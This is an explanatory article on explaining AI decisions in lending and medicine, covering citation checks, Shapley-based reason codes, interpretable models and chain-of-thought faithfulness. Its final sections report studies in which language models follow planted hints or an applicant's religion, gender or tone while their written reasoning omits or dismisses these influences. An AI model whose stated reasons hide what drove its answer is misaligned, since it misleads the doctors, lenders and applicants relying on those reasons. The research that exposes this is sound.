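Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open models of up to 14 billion parameters, mostly by changing dates and other numbers in Wikipedia passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still carried a citation. Within one family of models the rate rose with size, but this may not continue in the much larger models that hospitals and banks can now buy.

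The rate also depends on how believable the false value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, one model answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In some of those answers, the model may have rejected the passage because the date was absurd, rather than ignoring a passage that seemed sound. In about a quarter of the records, the largest model responded more usefully by giving the altered value, then the remembered one, and saying that the source seemed wrong.

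A model may use a document even when it can answer without one. One model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

Checking that a source supports an answer cannot show whether the answer came from that source. If the guideline gives 81 mg, the citation passes whether the model read the number there or remembered it. Abbas and colleagues report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling these two cases apart, and they give this as the reason. But their altered passages contradicted the remembered answers, so a good checker should have flagged those answers as unsupported. Their result is better evidence that the checkers miss wrong numbers.

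### What it costs to test use

Removing a passage is simpler than altering it, but gives weaker evidence. If two passages both give the dose as 81 mg, removing either one doesn't change the answer. A method called ContextCite deals with overlaps by removing many random combinations of text and estimating how much each part contributed. Abbas and colleagues ran it with 64 combinations per claim, which would require 640 extra passes through the model for an answer with ten claims. It still did no better than chance at separating answers the model remembered from those it took from the retrieved text.

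Testing a source by altering a fact takes as little as one extra run, or several if the model's answers vary between runs. Someone must also choose a believable false value and replace the true one everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates they measured. After they fixed this, 19% to 24% of cases were still undecided. The hospital also has to keep the false dose away from anyone who might act on it.

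Logs rarely contain such tests, partly because of cost and partly because logging software records events as they happen, while the test depends on what the model would have written from a different prompt. A hospital can run the test later if the model is still available and the hospital saved the passages, which common logging tools leave out by default. It could also test a sample of questions before adopting a system. That would give an error rate for the system but wouldn't show where a particular sentence in a patient's file came from.

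### When checking support is enough

A doctor who opens the guideline and finds 81 mg has a good reason to prescribe it, wherever the model got the number. Doctors often know a dose by heart and look up the reference afterwards. This is a convincing defence of citations for guideline statements, because the authority comes from the guideline and not from the model. But it requires the doctor to open the current version and confirm that it covers this patient. Peng and Feng treat that last point as a separate question, since a source may support a claim and still be inadequate for the person asking.

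The defence is weaker for a judgement about one person. In Voboril's test on 11 real corporate loan applications, the Erste Bank prototype marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to policy. One of the two it missed was a new loan's lack of covenants, which are promises a borrower makes, such as keeping to certain financial ratios. The file listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. A quote from that list would have been genuine but irrelevant to the new loan.

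Even relevant evidence may not be the reason for a recommendation. Suppose the bank had asked a language model to review the woman's loan file, and the model recommended refusal and cited her debt payments of 52% of income. The figure is in the file and is a plausible reason, but the recommendation may have depended on her short credit history or her address. Checking the citation can't rule this out. American lenders must give their actual reasons for refusing a loan, so the bank would need to lower the figure in a copy of the file, run the review several times, and see whether the recommendation changed.

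Citations don't reveal what an answer leaves out. Every sentence in the tired patient's visit note could have a sound citation to the transcript even though the note omits the instruction to repeat his blood test.

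## How are the reasons for a score computed, and are they right?

To find reasons for a low score, a bank usually compares the applicant with someone it would have accepted, and divides the difference between their scores among the facts on file. The arithmetic is seldom wrong, but the reasons also depend on whom the bank chooses for the comparison and how it divides the joint effect of two facts. The second choice matters less in simple models, which have fewer joint effects. The letter to the applicant need not mention either choice.

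### Models that a person can read

A scorecard is a table of points. Most scorecards come from logistic regression, a statistical method that became the standard in consumer lending by the 1990s. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since. Suppose the bank scores the woman's loan application with this table and lends at 120 points:

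| Fact | Points available | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 30%: 60; 30–45%: 40; over 45%: 15 | 52% | 15 |
| Length of credit history | Over 5 years: 55; 2–5 years: 35; under 2 years: 5 | 14 months | 5 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 70; one: 30; more: 0 | None | 70 |
| Total | | | 90 |

The table is the whole model, so explaining her score of 90 requires no second method. The letter still requires a comparison. Lenders often compare an applicant with the best possible values, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. On that basis, she lost 50 points for her history and 45 for her debts, so history comes first in the letter.

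The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. If those applicants average 45 points for debt and 25 for history, she is 30 points short on debt and 20 short on history, so debt is the first reason, though both orders accurately reflect the scorecard.

A scorecard gives a fact the same points whatever else is on file, and this limitation tempts lenders towards more complex models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of someone who uses 85% of their available credit. A scorecard treats this the same way in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments.

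A short decision tree can handle such combinations. Suppose a tree checks whether debt payments exceed 45% of income and, if they do, whether the credit history is under two years. It refuses only applicants who meet both conditions. The woman's path through the tree is the explanation, and it shows that changing either fact would have got her the loan.

Boosted trees add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A person could read any one tree but not follow how they all combine to produce a score. Explaining a score from such a model, or from a neural network, requires a separate method.

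### Dividing a score between two facts

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with boosted trees that give scores from 0 to 1, and lends to applicants who score 0.60 or above. The woman scores 0.30. The bank chooses a reference applicant with low debts and a long history, who scores 0.80. It then runs the model on two invented applicants, each with one of the woman's problems.

| Applicant | Debts | Credit history | Score |
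|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Low | Long | 0.80 |
| Invented | High | Long | 0.70 |
| Invented | Low | Short | 0.65 |
| The woman | High | Short | 0.30 |

High debts cost 0.10 if the history is long and 0.35 if it is short, so there is no single answer to how much her debts cost her. The Shapley value settles this by averaging. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are the two facts, and each gets its average effect over every order in which the bank could switch them from the reference applicant's values to hers:

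debt: ½ × (0.70 − 0.80) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.65) = −0.225

history: ½ × (0.65 − 0.80) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.275

Together they make −0.50, which is the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.30. For *n* facts, the value of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other facts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The term *v*(S) is the score of an applicant with the woman's values for the facts in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*. With two facts, each fraction is ½.

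Twenty facts can form over a million sets, so software takes shortcuts or works from a sample. The best-known method, SHAP, averages over many records instead of using one reference applicant. For refusal letters, Nair and colleagues proposed using a single reference applicant, partly because it needs less computation.

The bank turns the values into reason codes by sorting them and looking up a phrase for each. The woman's letter would list "credit history too short" and then "excessive obligations in relation to income".

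### What the ranking hides

She would have scored 0.65 with low debts and the same short history, or 0.70 with a long history and the same debts. Either change alone would have reversed the refusal, but she can't learn this from the letter. She may think she has to fix both, or start with her history because it is listed first, even though only time can lengthen it and she could start paying off debt immediately.

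Printing the Shapley values in the letter wouldn't help, because a model that behaves quite differently can produce the same ones:

| | The bank's model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts, long history | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| High debts, long history | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| Low debts, short history | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| High debts, short history | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of debt | −0.225 | −0.225 |
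| Shapley value of history | −0.275 | −0.275 |

Under the other model, fixing any one fact leaves her below 0.60. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proved a much more general result about all attribution methods that meet two conditions: the values add up to the total, and the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Under any such method, a model whose score rises with some fact can receive the same attribution as a model whose score falls with it.

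The letter may omit the fact most worth correcting. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an applicant with four problems. Late payments add 3 units of risk and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of credit cards add 4 units, but only in combination. The Shapley value assigns 2 of those units to each, so a letter with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the card use would remove all 4 units. If the credit bureau had misreported her card balance, she would have no reason to check it.

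Ranking each fact by how much the score would improve if that fact alone changed would address this problem, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that it fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if *either* of two facts is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. They offer no rule that works in both cases, and conclude that a lender should have to justify its choice of rule by the purpose of the letter.

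### Who is the reference applicant?

Suppose the bank had chosen a reference applicant with high debts and a long history, who scores 0.70 and would get the loan. The woman's debts match this applicant's, so debt gets 0 and history gets the whole −0.40. If the reference applicant instead has low debts and a short history (0.65, also accepted), history gets 0 and debt gets −0.35. The bank could therefore blame her history, her debts or both, depending on which reference applicant it chose, even though the model and her record stay the same.

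Nair and colleagues list several options, including the median of each fact and the point on the borderline closest to the refused applicant, and write that their method works with any of them. Their illustration uses a favourable applicant at the 75th percentile of every fact. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone only just above the cut-off, because the letter should tell an applicant where she fell short of the standard for approval, which is lower than an excellent customer's profile. This seems right, but it only narrows the choice, because both alternative reference applicants in the loan example are fairly near the cut-off and they produce opposite reasons.

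Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit files and boosted trees to measure how much the choice of reference applicants matters. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 drawn from those who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 from that group that the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the fitted model mattered less. When the researchers replaced the model with the true risks from the simulation and kept the same reference applicants, the main reason changed for only about 7%.

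In one simulated case, an applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on one account and was using 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with the broader group, late payments were the main reason for her score, because that group also used 53% on average but only about half of them had paid late. When she was compared with the similar group, credit use became the main reason, because everyone in that group had paid late but they used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, and real credit files may behave differently.

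### Local surrogates, counterfactuals and heat maps

LIME, a method from 2016, explains one decision by fitting a simple stand-in for the model (a *local surrogate*). It needs the applicant's record and a way to run the model. It makes many altered copies of the record, scores them with the model, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The output is a list of coefficients, one for each fact in the record.

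The four applicants in the loan example can illustrate LIME on a small scale. If all four count equally, the formula takes off 0.225 for high debts and 0.275 for a short history, which in this example equal the Shapley values. If the reference applicant gets no weight, because she differs from the woman in both facts, the formula takes off 0.35 and 0.40. It then fits the other three applicants perfectly but gives the reference applicant a score of 1.05, above the maximum of 1. The result therefore depends on how much weight the software gives to applicants who differ from the one being explained. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusal letters because refused and accepted applicants may differ too much for one linear formula to fit both.

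To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software takes the record, the model, the cut-off and a list of facts that may change, and searches for the smallest change that would get the applicant accepted. The output is a statement such as "with low debts, you would have got the loan". The Shapley values did not include this information. Under the other model in the table above, the same search would find that she had to change both facts.

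The search needs a definition of "smallest", but nobody can say whether ten percentage points of debt is a smaller change than ten months of history. Nair and colleagues add that applicants can change some facts more easily than others, and that the borderline is itself estimated from data. The software can also propose an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a card's balance, limit and percentage in use are linked by arithmetic, so one can't change alone. Even a sensible counterfactual doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank may have refitted its model by the time the applicant applies again.

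For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas of the image that most affected the score for a given label, such as "pneumonia". One simple method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops. Faster methods use the network's internal values to calculate how sensitive the score is to each area.

These maps often miss the finding on chest X-rays. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heat-map methods against the areas radiologists had marked. All seven were significantly worse at locating the findings than a human benchmark. The best of them, Grad-CAM, fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

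A heat map that misses the finding may still accurately show what the model relied on. Suppose a model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A correct heat map would highlight the drain and not the lung, and the hospital would have good reason to stop using the model. A radiologist can't tell from one misplaced patch of colour whether the map or the model is wrong.

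*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that SHAP and LIME highlight the inputs that influenced a prediction but don't show what the model has learned about them. If a lactate blood test raised a patient's sepsis score, the attribution would look the same whether the model had responded to the result or to the fact that a worried doctor had ordered the test.

### Do the methods agree with each other?

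Explanation methods often disagree about the reasons for a score. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work.

Tests of which explanation is faithful also disagree. One common test removes the named fact and checks how much the support for the decision falls. Another keeps only the named fact and checks how much support remains. Suppose the woman's letter names her short history. Giving her a long history raises her score to 0.70 and reverses the refusal, so the reason passes the removal test. But an applicant whose only problem is a short history scores 0.65 and gets the loan, so the reason fails the other test. Under the other model in the table, the reason fails the removal test and passes the other. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests check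 different claims, and that someone first has to decide whether a reason code means that the bank would have lent without this problem or that the problem was enough for a refusal.

A different kind of disagreement appears when a bank retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete all at once. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely mainly on either one. A ranking that stays the same for all these models is therefore wrong about some of them, unless it declares the two inputs tied, which makes it incomplete.

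They also simulated 10,000 loan applications, with five correlated kinds of income among the inputs, and trained 25 boosted-tree models that differed only in their random seeds. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the researchers used. The problem is smaller in actual letters, because the most common switch was between salary and bonus, and a lender would probably report both as insufficient income.

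The instability occurs only when inputs are both correlated and similarly important. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of inputs in data on 32,581 real loans from the company Lending Club. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used credit card data from Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks from model to model, while the ranks of those in the middle changed. The main reason given in a letter may therefore be more reliable than the third or fourth.

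Feature rankings can be unstable on medical data too. In a well-known breast cancer biopsy dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Across 50 retrained models, each measurement ranked above the other about half the time, although published studies had reported their order as a finding. Caraker and colleagues found instability in six of nine datasets they class as healthcare, but one of the nine concerns software defects and another concerns the biodegradation of chemicals.

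Their remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more models, which made the main reasons in the loan simulation completely stable. They call the averaged ranking defensible for refusal letters. But American law requires the reasons for the decision the lender actually made, and the bank used a single model. Averaging the explanations therefore looks sound only if the bank also averages the scores it uses to decide on loans.

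### What Earnest's records showed

A lender can also send wrong reasons without making any of these mistakes. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General for $2.5 million in July 2025. Much of the case concerned alleged discrimination, so the settlement was not only for the allegedly inaccurate letters. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing.

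The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, describes how the letters allegedly came to give wrong reasons. Employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including the average loan default rate at their college, but some versions of the menu lacked some of these factors. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. An applicant who lost points because of her college could therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason.

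Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to explain the scoring model's refusal "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The employee's explanation was a guess, but it would have looked like any other reason in the file.

Earnest's records of human decisions were even less complete. Its written policy required senior approval for any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approval and price, and the company had no set way to record when or why they did. The Attorney General's office cites internal messages in which underwriters were unsure whether to approve an application.

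Under the settlement, Earnest must record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used the prediction and the outcome. It must document every underwriting decision and keep the documentation for four years, compared with 25 months under Regulation B. It must also list each model's parameters and dates of use, have methods to ensure its credit models are interpretable, and be able to check every reason in every letter. With these records, an investigator could rerun the model on a refused application and compare the result with the letter.

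### Should lenders and hospitals use only models that people can read?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that an added explanation can't match such a model perfectly, because if it did, one could discard the model and use the explanation instead. In Rudin's view, explaining black boxes therefore perpetuates bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box and criticizes most people for never trying to build anything else.

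The argument works well against LIME, which fits a substitute model. It is weaker against Shapley values, which can be exactly right about the comparison they make. But that comparison may not be the one the applicant needs. A scorecard has some of the same problem, as the two possible orders of reasons in the first example show. A readable model also doesn't guarantee a correct letter. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen, and the problem with the menu would have arisen with any model.

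The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models predict less well. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners hesitate to give up the accuracy of black boxes and prefer to add explanations afterwards. Accuracy matters to applicants too, because a less accurate credit model refuses more people who would have repaid. The loss of accuracy should be largest where many facts interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes this point about additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, but also notes that they remain competitive on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a loan file).

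The size of the loss depends heavily on the choice of readable model. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one curve for each input and usually some terms for pairs of inputs, so a person can inspect every part. For each model, they calculated how much lower the best error on each dataset was than the model's own, then averaged this gap over the datasets. The last column of the table applies each average gap to a dataset where the best model's error is 10.

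| Model, after tuning | Average gap to the best error | Error if the best is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 9.0% | 11.0 |
| EBM | 15.0% | 11.8 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 31.4% | 14.6 |

So moving from boosted trees to an EBM sacrifices much less accuracy than moving to a plain regression. The gap varies widely between datasets. On the seven in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression trailed XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, by between 0.015 and 0.616 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. TabArena's averages also may not hold for a bank's own loans, because the benchmark leaves out data that need to be split by date, and borrowers change with the economy.

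Readable models do better in other comparisons. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs ranked above XGBoost on average, though the task was to predict quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes such as default. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a way to build points tables that a person can add up by hand and that, in many cases, perform almost as well as boosted trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), as strong evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. But when Billa and colleagues tested readable models on 79 yes-or-no tasks, no type was reliably best, so a lender can't rely on a benchmark alone to choose one.

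Rudin's position looks strong as a default for tabular decisions like the loan. A good additive model loses only a modest amount of accuracy on average, and the bank can check its reasons. The case is harder to make for chest X-rays, because the inputs are pixels and a points table can't replace a neural network.

An EBM fitted to the loan example could subtract 0.10 for high debts, 0.15 for a short credit history and a further 0.25 for having both. That last term is easy to read, but the bank would still have to decide how to report it in the letter. It could split the 0.25 equally between the two factors, which gives the Shapley values again, or it could write "short credit history combined with high debts", which is closer to what the model computed and more useful to the applicant.

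A bank that doubts whether a readable model would be accurate enough can train both kinds on its past loans and test them on later ones. Billa and colleagues found that some readable models take much longer to train, but a bank would need to train only once for each new version.

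## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model's chain of thought is an unreliable account of how it reached its answer. When a problem is hard, the model may need to write out steps to solve it, and the text then shows much of the work. But in a judgement such as whether to grant a loan, a fact the model never mentions can influence the result.

### Why the text might be faithful, and why it might not

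A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and it computes each token from the ones before it, so the text it has already written can hold intermediate results. If the woman's loan file lists monthly payments of $1,450, $700 and $450, a model reviewing it might write that they total $2,600, then divide that total by an income of $5,000 to get 52%. If someone changed the written total to $2,100 and let the model continue, it would probably arrive at 42%. In a case like this, the written steps are part of the calculation, and a reader can follow them.

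Models can also solve many problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well models solve competition mathematics problems when they must answer immediately. GPT-6 Astra could solve about half of the problems that would take a skilled person 30.9 minutes, while the equivalent figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Even so, a model probably needs no written steps to make a yes-or-no recommendation on a short loan file.

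Training doesn't guarantee a complete account either. A company can reward a model for correct answers without checking whether the reasoning mentions everything that mattered. If it also rewards reasoning that reads well, the model may learn to write convincing reasons whether or not they are the real ones. One precaution is to avoid scoring the reasoning during training. Anthropic (2025) said in a note added to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought. But models also learn from text in which people justify decisions, and people seldom write that an applicant's name influenced them.

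*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research on both sides of this question. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The paper also cites a proposal to treat the chain of thought as an "externalized computational state". This makes it more like scratch paper than a message to a reader, since it can be essential to a calculation without showing why the model did that calculation.

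### How researchers test written reasoning

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to compare with its written reasoning, so they change something and observe whether the answer and the reasoning change with it.

The most common test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with an added line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".
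3. If the model now answers B, the hint was probably the cause.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In a second kind of test, the researcher cuts the written reasoning short, deletes a step or inserts an error, then lets the model continue from there. If the model still gets 52% after the researcher changes the total to $2,100, either it didn't rely on the written total or it corrected the error without writing the correction down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used inserted errors and found that task difficulty influences how much the written steps affect the answer.

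The third test changes a fact in the input. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher changes the factor identified as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. If the model gave the woman's debts as its reason for recommending refusal, but still recommends refusal when the bank lowers them in a copy of the file, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

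A model can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares tests that edit the text with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. It describes the two kinds of faithfulness these tests measure as related but asymmetric, so training a model to improve on one may not improve the other equally.

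Hint tests became prominent in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt could influence a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Anthropic researchers repeated the tests in 2025 with reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that when those models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The paper also cites work that found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary ones, but far from perfect.

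*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes evidence that the problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial and cover only one cue at a time. In one set of tests, models could answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasons each time. Each answer might look sound in a log, and a reader would have to see both to know that something was wrong.

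### Tests on medical exam questions

Afolabi and colleagues ran several of these tests on three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the first test, each model had to give up to five reasons before its answer and support each reason with an exact quote from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quote at a time and asked the question again.

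| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before any removal, out of 100 | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons were frequently unfaithful, because about nine in ten could be removed without changing the answer. They call this likely evidence, not proof, but even that seems too strong, because the test edits the question rather than the reasoning, and a fact can influence an answer without being necessary to it.

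The researchers' own example shows why an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the reason it gave. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. These findings point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The model's first reason quoted "recurrent bacterial infections". When the researchers blanked out those words, the model lost almost no information, because the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. If they had removed the silver hair instead, the infections and the blood cells would still have suggested the same diagnosis. A good doctor would also have kept that diagnosis, even after taking the hair into account the first time.

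The researchers also argue that removals helped more often than they hurt. The table shows why this is misleading. For ChatGPT-5, the 31% rescue rate applies to only eight wrong answers, or about 2.5 answers' worth of improvement. The 5% damage rate applies to 92 right answers, which is about 4.6 answers' worth of harm. Average accuracy fell for all three models. (For Claude, the text of the paper gives a fall of one point and a table gives eight. The damage and rescue rates fit the larger figure.)

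A second test checked whether the models would follow a pattern in the position of the right answer. Each prompt began with three solved examples in which the answer was always B. When the right answer to the new question was not B, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. Turpin and colleagues had found a strong effect from a similar cue in older models. Newer models may be less susceptible, or the exam questions may have been too easy to show the effect.

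The third test added a line naming an option as correct. When the named option was wrong, all three models usually followed it:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

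This is much better evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the first test. The models had mostly answered correctly without the hint, so it must have caused most of the wrong answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini supported those answers with ordinary medical arguments. Mentioning the hint didn't reduce its influence on Claude, which chose the wrong option 80% of the time either way.

The size of the problem is less certain. Software searched for phrases containing the word "hint", so it could have missed a model that referred to "the suggested answer". The researchers also asked the models to write only two to four sentences. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 normally reason in hidden text before they write a visible answer. That hidden text may have mentioned the hint, but a doctor would have read only the visible sentences.

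In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that suggests migraine. A model can reasonably take the letter into account, as a doctor would. But if the model also answers migraine and lists only symptoms as its reasons, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. A hospital that keeps the whole prompt will at least have the letter on record.

Finally, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' answers to 30 questions from AskDocs, a forum where people describe their symptoms. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Lay people found Gemini's answers easiest to understand and ChatGPT's hardest, but rated all three about equally overall. None of the raters could observe how a model had reached its answer, so their ratings are evidence about which answers people find convincing but can't show which ones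 were faithful.

### More kinds of hint, and X-rays

How often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint it used depends heavily on the model and the hint. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues gave seven models 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint, and collected more than 189,000 responses. When a model switched to the option in the hint, they used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. GPT-4o's reasoning did so in 20% to 30% of these cases, compared with up to 84% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with downloadable weights.

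For two kinds of hint, the average across models was below 10%. One kind implied the answer through the prompt's structure or information about the question, and the other encouraged the model to be consistent with a previous response. The second kind could easily arise in a hospital if software passed an earlier draft back to the model. This kind of hint rarely changed the final answer, but when it did, the reasoning seldom mentioned the hint.

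GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models (82.8% of questions right) and QwQ-32B the least (78.2%). A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-4o, whose reasoning was much less open about outside influences than QwQ-32B's. Ji and colleagues did not score o4-mini-high, another of the seven, for openness because it often declined to give explicit reasoning.

Explanations of medical images did even worse. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, asked six models questions about chest X-rays while altering the text or the image. They scored the explanations partly on causal attribution, or whether an explanation identified what influenced the answer. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%. The gap was smaller for clinical fidelity, at 36.1% against 31.7%.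 Some open-source models answered as accurately as the proprietary ones, so a hospital that tested only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

Added text changed the explanations more than changes to the image did. A model can therefore write a detailed description of an X-ray that depends more on the wording of the request than on the image. The automatic scores are most trustworthy for attribution, where they agreed strongly with radiologists' judgements in a check with four readers. They agreed moderately on fidelity and only weakly on whether the tone was suitably confident.

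### Loan decisions and an unmentioned religion

A lender has a harder problem than these tests suggest. Real applications contain no planted hints, so the lender has to discover which facts influence the model without knowing where to look. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built software to search for such facts, which they call *unverbalized biases*. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair.

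The software first has a language model read a few applications and propose facts that might matter, such as gender or writing style. For each fact, it makes two versions of every application that are meant to differ only in that respect. The model under test then approves or rejects both. Let D₁ be the number of applications that the model approves only in the first version, and D₂ the number that it approves only in the second. A fact counts as an unverbalized bias if

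- D₁ and D₂ differ by more than chance would explain, and
- the reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In one comparison, they varied the applicant's religion in the applications they gave to Claude Sonnet 4. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 approvals. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

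One pair of loan applications differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, but approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either response would look sensible to a loan officer who saw it alone. Lenders in the United States may not discriminate by religion, but a bank there could send a refusal letter about debts without knowing that anything was wrong.

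Gender and tone had the same kind of influence as religion. Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 2 to 3 points, usually without citing gender. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A bank that tested only for race and sex would have missed the effect of tone.

These results show that religion influenced decisions across many applications, but they don't show which individual decisions it changed. The researchers ran each version once, so some decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no religious influence for the reasoning to mention. To find out whether religion affected the decision on one application, the bank would have to run both versions of it many times and compare the approval rates.

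The search can also miss some of the most misleading reasoning, because the software counts a fact as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, describing demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, the reasoning would be false as well as incomplete, but the software would still remove the detail from the list of unverbalized biases.

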